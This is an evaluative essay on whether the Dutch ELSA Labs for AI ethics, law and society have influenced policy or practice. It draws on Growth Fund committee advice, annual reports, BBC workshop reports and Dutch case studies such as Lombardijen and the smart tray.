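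Residents of Lombardijen were tired of studies that brought them nothing, so the AI MAPS researchers picked up litter, joined neighbourhood watch walks and baked cakes before they collected any data. Residents kept coming back to later events, which is decent evidence that the approach built some trust, though it comes from the researchers themselves.

The interviews about AI-powered cameras were less encouraging. Many residents said they could have a stronger ethical opinion about them but saw no point, because the technology would come anyway. The researchers had improved their relationship with the residents but had no power over the people who decide about cameras. They acknowledge that their use of ChatGPT to make pictures of an ideal Lombardijen may itself be an example of technology arriving whether residents want it or not.

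In *ELSA 2.0*, van Houdt cites Zwart and Nelis for two criticisms of earlier ELSA programmes, that they had little or no impact on policy and that they were biased towards technology. Ryan and Blok raise a related concern in *Stop re-inventing the wheel*, urging ELSA researchers to align their work with RRI. The food lab's method does draw on RRI.

Van Houdt replies that AI MAPS aims to be more relevant to policy and seriously considers a "No AI" option in every case study. That option is a good safeguard because outsiders can check whether any of the lab's cases ends with advice against using AI. If none does, the option probably means little.

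The promise of more influence on policy is harder to keep. One resident of Lombardijen phoned the researchers to say that they meant well but the result would be "another report that ends up in a drawer at city hall". The resident thought the money for their salaries would be better spent on the neighbourhood. Van Iersel and colleagues include the call in their paper and write that it "remains to be seen" whether the approach can change policy.

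## Outside assessments and use of the labs' work in practice

The researchers in Lombardijen left open whether their work would change policy. The National Growth Fund, one of the funders, has an independent advisory committee of experts from science, business and education, which publishes its judgements. The committee assesses AiNed as a whole, including AiNed's ELSA Labs. Its remit excludes the first six funded labs, which have had the most time to produce results, because their money came from elsewhere.

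### €8 million for more labs

In the first round, the cabinet granted AiNed €44 million from the Growth Fund and set aside another €44 million, which AiNed would get if it made enough progress in its first year on its performance indicators and in running the programme. In 2024 the applicants asked for the full reserved amount, partly for purposes not in the original plan. The committee recommended €28.5 million and let the rest lapse, according to Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds' *Advies voorwaardelijke toekenningen en reserveringen* (2024).

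| Part of AiNed | Requested | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships for AI researchers | €9m | €9m |
| ELSA Labs | €8m | €8m |
| European programmes | €10m | €10m |
| Three "system breakthrough" projects | €15m | nothing |
| Running the programme | €2m | €1.5m |
| **Total** | **€44m** | **€28.5m** |

The committee briefly explained why it backed the labs. It had considered them important when AiNed first applied, and now thought they mattered more because both the technology and the social, ethical and legal questions around it had become more complex. Its one criticism was that the current plans seemed to concentrate on the legal aspects of AI, and it asked the applicants to keep the ethical and social aspects in view.

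The committee's advice supports having ELSA Labs but does not show whether the existing ones work well. The committee could not have judged this from AiNed's own labs, because NWO announced the first of them in March 2025, nine months after the advice.

The funding was formally conditional on progress. The committee had asked the applicants to report results, indicators and spending for every part of the programme, yet its published advice mentions none of these for the labs. The committee may have seen figures that it did not publish. But the same document covers a circular plastics programme in much more detail, going through six conditions one by one and noting that the programme had not yet installed equipment at its demonstration sites.

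The approval still has some value as an assessment, because the committee refused to fund the breakthrough projects. It said the application did not describe their goals, their budgets or how AiNed would select them. It also wanted to know why they would benefit the economy more than the activities they were replacing.

That last objection reflects the fund's economic purpose. The committee was convinced that the labs serve this purpose too but did not explain how. A lab might do so by helping a manufacturer adopt AI that it would otherwise have avoided. It is less obvious how the committee would credit a lab that persuaded a city to drop a camera system, although that would be a clear change in how someone uses AI.

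The cabinet followed the advice on 12 July 2024, according to Rijksdienst voor Ondernemend Nederland. One of the four labs that NWO then funded has a strongly legal focus; Radboud University gives its title as "Legal, Regulatory, and Policy Aspects of Clinical Decision Support Systems". The health equity lab is at least as much about ethics and society as about law. The selection therefore looks more balanced than the plans that worried the committee, though NWO may have made it without the committee's prompting.

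### What the annual report counts

*Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds, covers AiNed in two pages. The results for 2025 include €55.7 million in private contributions and a national AI conference with 850 participants. More than 100 small and medium-sized companies were developing AI innovations under one of the subsidy schemes. The four ELSA grants appear under "infrastructure", alongside grants for four innovation labs and five learning communities.

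The two pages contain no findings from the ELSA Labs and name no organisation that uses their work. The labs had barely started, so this does not count against them, but the entry only records funding and is not evidence of results.

The plans for the following years are a little more worrying. For 2026, AiNed lists more help for start-ups, the opening of the innovation labs, and preparations for new rounds of learning communities and fellowships, but not the ELSA Labs. The committee also wants AiNed to focus its instruments more on building a national AI industry. AiNed's long-term aim is for the Netherlands to keep or improve its place in an AI readiness index, though the committee concedes that such rankings do not correspond directly to the programme's own indicators. The index would probably not change if, for example, an ELSA Lab led a hospital to stop using an unfair diagnostic system.

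Some other projects in the annual report have figures for uptake. Techkwadraat, which introduces children to science and technology, reports that 70% of primary and secondary schools take part. That figure shows that organisations outside the project are using what it offers, though it doesn't measure what the children learn. An equivalent for the ELSA Labs might be the number of hospitals that apply a lab's guidelines when they buy AI.

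The committee relied on ministries for its information, and the ministries had usually asked the projects for it. The committee states that it verified this information, partly through regular conversations with the same ministries. AiNed's coordinator is the foundation behind AI Coalition 4 NL, so information about the labs probably comes originally from people who want them to succeed.

The committee gained some first-hand knowledge from its 32 working visits in 2025, during which members could ask critical questions. One of these visits was to AiNed in Utrecht in September. The pages on AiNed are not purely promotional. For example, they include the programme's decision to replace its target of training 10,000 employees with more tailored training for each company. However, they contain no findings about the ELSA Labs from the September visit.

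The committee thinks some projects across the fund pay too little attention to what will happen to their results when the funding ends. It describes two main ways for results to survive: companies can turn them into products, or governments can build them into policy.

ELSA Labs will mostly need the second route. There may be a market for an interface that keeps one operator in control of several boats, but guidelines on fair medical AI need a hospital, a regulator or a ministry to adopt them. The committee advises starting on this well before the funding ends, so the first five NWO labs, whose grants run out in 2027 or 2028, would need to start now.

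### The evaluation of the whole fund

In March 2026, the research firm Dialogic began a larger evaluation for the Ministry of Economic Affairs, examining the effectiveness and efficiency of the Growth Fund. Dialogic's *Midterm evaluation National Growth Fund* (2026) gives autumn 2026 as the expected date of the final report. A web search on 6 December 2026 did not find the report, though it may have come out too recently to appear in the results. Two searches that day for a midterm review of AiNed itself also found nothing.

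The finished evaluation may contain little about the ELSA Labs. Dialogic is combining existing interim evaluations of 18 of the 48 projects that ministries run, and its announcement does not name the 18. Even if AiNed is among them, the labs are only a small part of it.

Expectations should also be modest. In January 2025 the economics minister, Dirk Beljaarts, warned parliament in *Kamerbrief Evaluatieonderzoek Nationaal Groeifonds* that the projects would still be well under way in 2026 and that not all their effects could have appeared by then. He expected the evaluation to focus on progress and first results.

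Dialogic is doing new, detailed research on only two projects, which concern green steel and charging stations for electric lorries. It uses contribution analysis and process tracing, which would suit the ELSA Labs well. In contribution analysis, researchers set out step by step how a project should lead to a result, then check the evidence for each step and consider other explanations for the result. In process tracing, they look for evidence that a particular cause would have left behind, such as a memo that recommends a change shortly before someone makes it.

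Neither method needs a control group. This is an advantage for the labs because the Netherlands has only one national police force, so nobody can compare it with an identical force that had no contact with ELSA researchers.

### First place in a ranking

The labs themselves have made a much bolder claim. In her welcome to the Netherlands AI Coalition's 2024 magazine, Mirjam Plantinga, who leads the network project, writes that the Netherlands ranks first in the Global Index on Responsible AI partly because the ELSA Labs exist.

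The magazine supports this claim with a link to the index's website, but gives no score or breakdown showing what the labs contributed. It quotes the index's definition of responsible AI, which covers the design, development, deployment and governance of AI, all human rights, and every stage of a system's life. The definition is so broad that a handful of research consortia can probably explain only a small part of a country's position. The claim should count as Plantinga's own until someone confirms it from the index's data.

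If she is right, though, the index would reward the Netherlands for having ELSA Labs, whether or not anyone used their work. A high ranking would suggest that people abroad had noticed the labs, which has some value, but it wouldn't show whether the labs had changed any AI system.

### Two reports for the BBC

The media lab's work at the BBC is much better evidence because it involves a particular organisation and people who make decisions about AI there. Hannes Cools and Anna Schjøtt Hansen ran two connected projects, one on the BBC's transparency about AI and one on how it makes decisions about AI. They observed and interviewed staff, held three workshops, and worked closely with the BBC's researchers, lawyers, data scientists and editors.

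The workshops let the researchers check their first conclusions with the people they had studied and let staff help devise solutions. Cools and Schjøtt Hansen then turned the material into two internal reports, which they presented to the people involved in April 2024. The problems they mention include a lack of clarity and "decision asymmetries". They do not explain the second term in the magazine, but it suggests that some groups at the BBC have more say over AI than others.

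The reports are output. The workshops are a modest form of uptake, since BBC staff used them to reflect on their own practices, which Schjøtt Hansen considers an immediate benefit. This does not show whether anyone at the BBC acted on the reports. In 2024 the researchers expected the reports to "support future practices at the BBC", which is a forecast of uptake and perhaps of an effect.

To establish an effect, one would have to find a decision that changed, such as the BBC giving editors a formal say in which AI tools it buys or changing how it labels AI-generated content. Process tracing would then involve comparing the rules from before and after April 2024 and asking whoever drafted the new ones where the ideas came from.

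A change at the BBC could also have many other causes. The BBC has its own lawyers and data scientists, and many media organisations wrote rules for generative AI in response to ChatGPT at around the same time. Timing alone would therefore not be enough to show that the reports caused a change.

The researchers planned to publish their findings in a journal article written with the BBC. Joint authorship is a good sign that the BBC took the work seriously, but it also means that an account from outside the partnership would still be valuable.

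The BBC case shows that an ELSA Lab can work with decision-makers inside a large organisation, which is encouraging for the method. Because the BBC is British, the case matters for the use of AI in the Netherlands only if Dutch organisations apply its lessons. Cools and Schjøtt Hansen intended their recommendations for other media organisations too, and the lab's own partners include obvious candidates, such as RTL and DPG Media.

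### Dutch cases

The 2024 magazine also describes work that could change how Dutch organisations use AI. The table sorts the main cases and includes Lombardijen, which comes from the public safety lab's later paper.

| Case | Output | Uptake | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart tray (food lab) | Analysis of privacy and consent | The tray's own developers work with the ethicists | Possible change in how the tray stores data |
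| Team design patterns (defence lab) | Patterns, papers and prototypes | Experts tried the naval interfaces | Hoped for |
| School programme (health lab) | Lessons on health technology | Over 100 schools visited, according to the lab | Not measured |
| Lombardijen (public safety lab) | Paper and workshops | Residents took part | Left open by the researchers |

The smart tray is the closest example of a practical effect. Guido Camps describes the work with ethicists, philosophers and legal scholars as fundamental to the development process. His opinion on this counts for more than an ethicist's would because he is building the product. But his team is part of the food lab, so if the tray did change, the lab would have influenced its own technology. That is easier than influencing a company that has already built something and wants to sell it.

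The food lab's other results are hard to classify as finished or planned. Its magazine entry lists best-practice cases for AI in farming and food among the lab's "concrete outcomes", but the next sentence lists best-practice cases among the things the lab expects to provide. Perhaps some were ready and others were not, but the entry doesn't name any.

The lab's approach has also reached Data4Food, a European research project on the agricultural data economy. Roeland Veraart, a postdoctoral researcher in Wageningen who works on the project, reports that its team heard presentations on the ELSA approach at a meeting about the project's future strategy. This could be the start of uptake among researchers, but hearing presentations does not mean the team will use the approach.

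The defence lab's researchers work at military bases, including the Defence Helicopter Command in Gilze-Rijen, and the lab wants its work to shape military doctrine and training. Doctrine and training are good places to look for an effect, because a revised manual or a new course would be documented. In 2024 Ivana Akrum and Marlijn Heijnen were still investigating whether team design patterns help with ethical and legal problems. They wrote that if the patterns proved useful in various contexts, the armed forces could include them in their AI design processes. Outsiders may struggle to find out whether this has happened, since armed forces don't publish everything about how they design their systems.

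The public safety lab's fieldwork with the police gave it access to the organisation, which can easily be mistaken for influence. The fieldwork would count as uptake only if the police used something the researchers produced, such as the promised recommendations on surveillance.

The health lab has a patient and public advisory board that meets four times a year. The board is a welcome way for the public to influence the lab, but it doesn't show that the lab influences others. The lab also credits its regional partnerships with helping it win follow-up funding. That funding may keep the research going, but it is weak evidence that any hospital uses the results.

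The magazine mostly reports intentions for the poverty and debt lab. Steffi Kohl hopes to influence policy and practice, and Cassy Juhasz wants to make a tangible difference to people in Heerlen and beyond. The lab's method includes trying out solutions in real settings and evaluating the outcomes. An evaluation of a pilot offering people help before their debts grow would be far more informative than another description of the method.

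Some of these hopes may have come true in the more than two years since the magazine appeared. The partners would know best. Evidence in their contributions to the third edition, by Plantinga and colleagues, would be a statement in which a partner names a decision, explains what it would otherwise have done and credits the lab with the difference.

Other parts of AiNed could also use the labs' work. One AiNed learning community, led by Zuyd University of Applied Sciences, brings students and care workers together to experiment with AI. It has a grant of about €2.3 million, and its partners include hospitals and care organisations in Limburg, the province where the poverty and debt lab is based. Zuyd researchers already work in that lab. According to Rijksdienst voor Ondernemend Nederland, the participants are to work within an ethically and legally responsible framework, but the agency's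 project summary does not specify which one.

The ELSA Labs exist to develop such frameworks. The first phase of the learning community runs until December 2027, so its partners still have time to try one out on the AI they use with patients.
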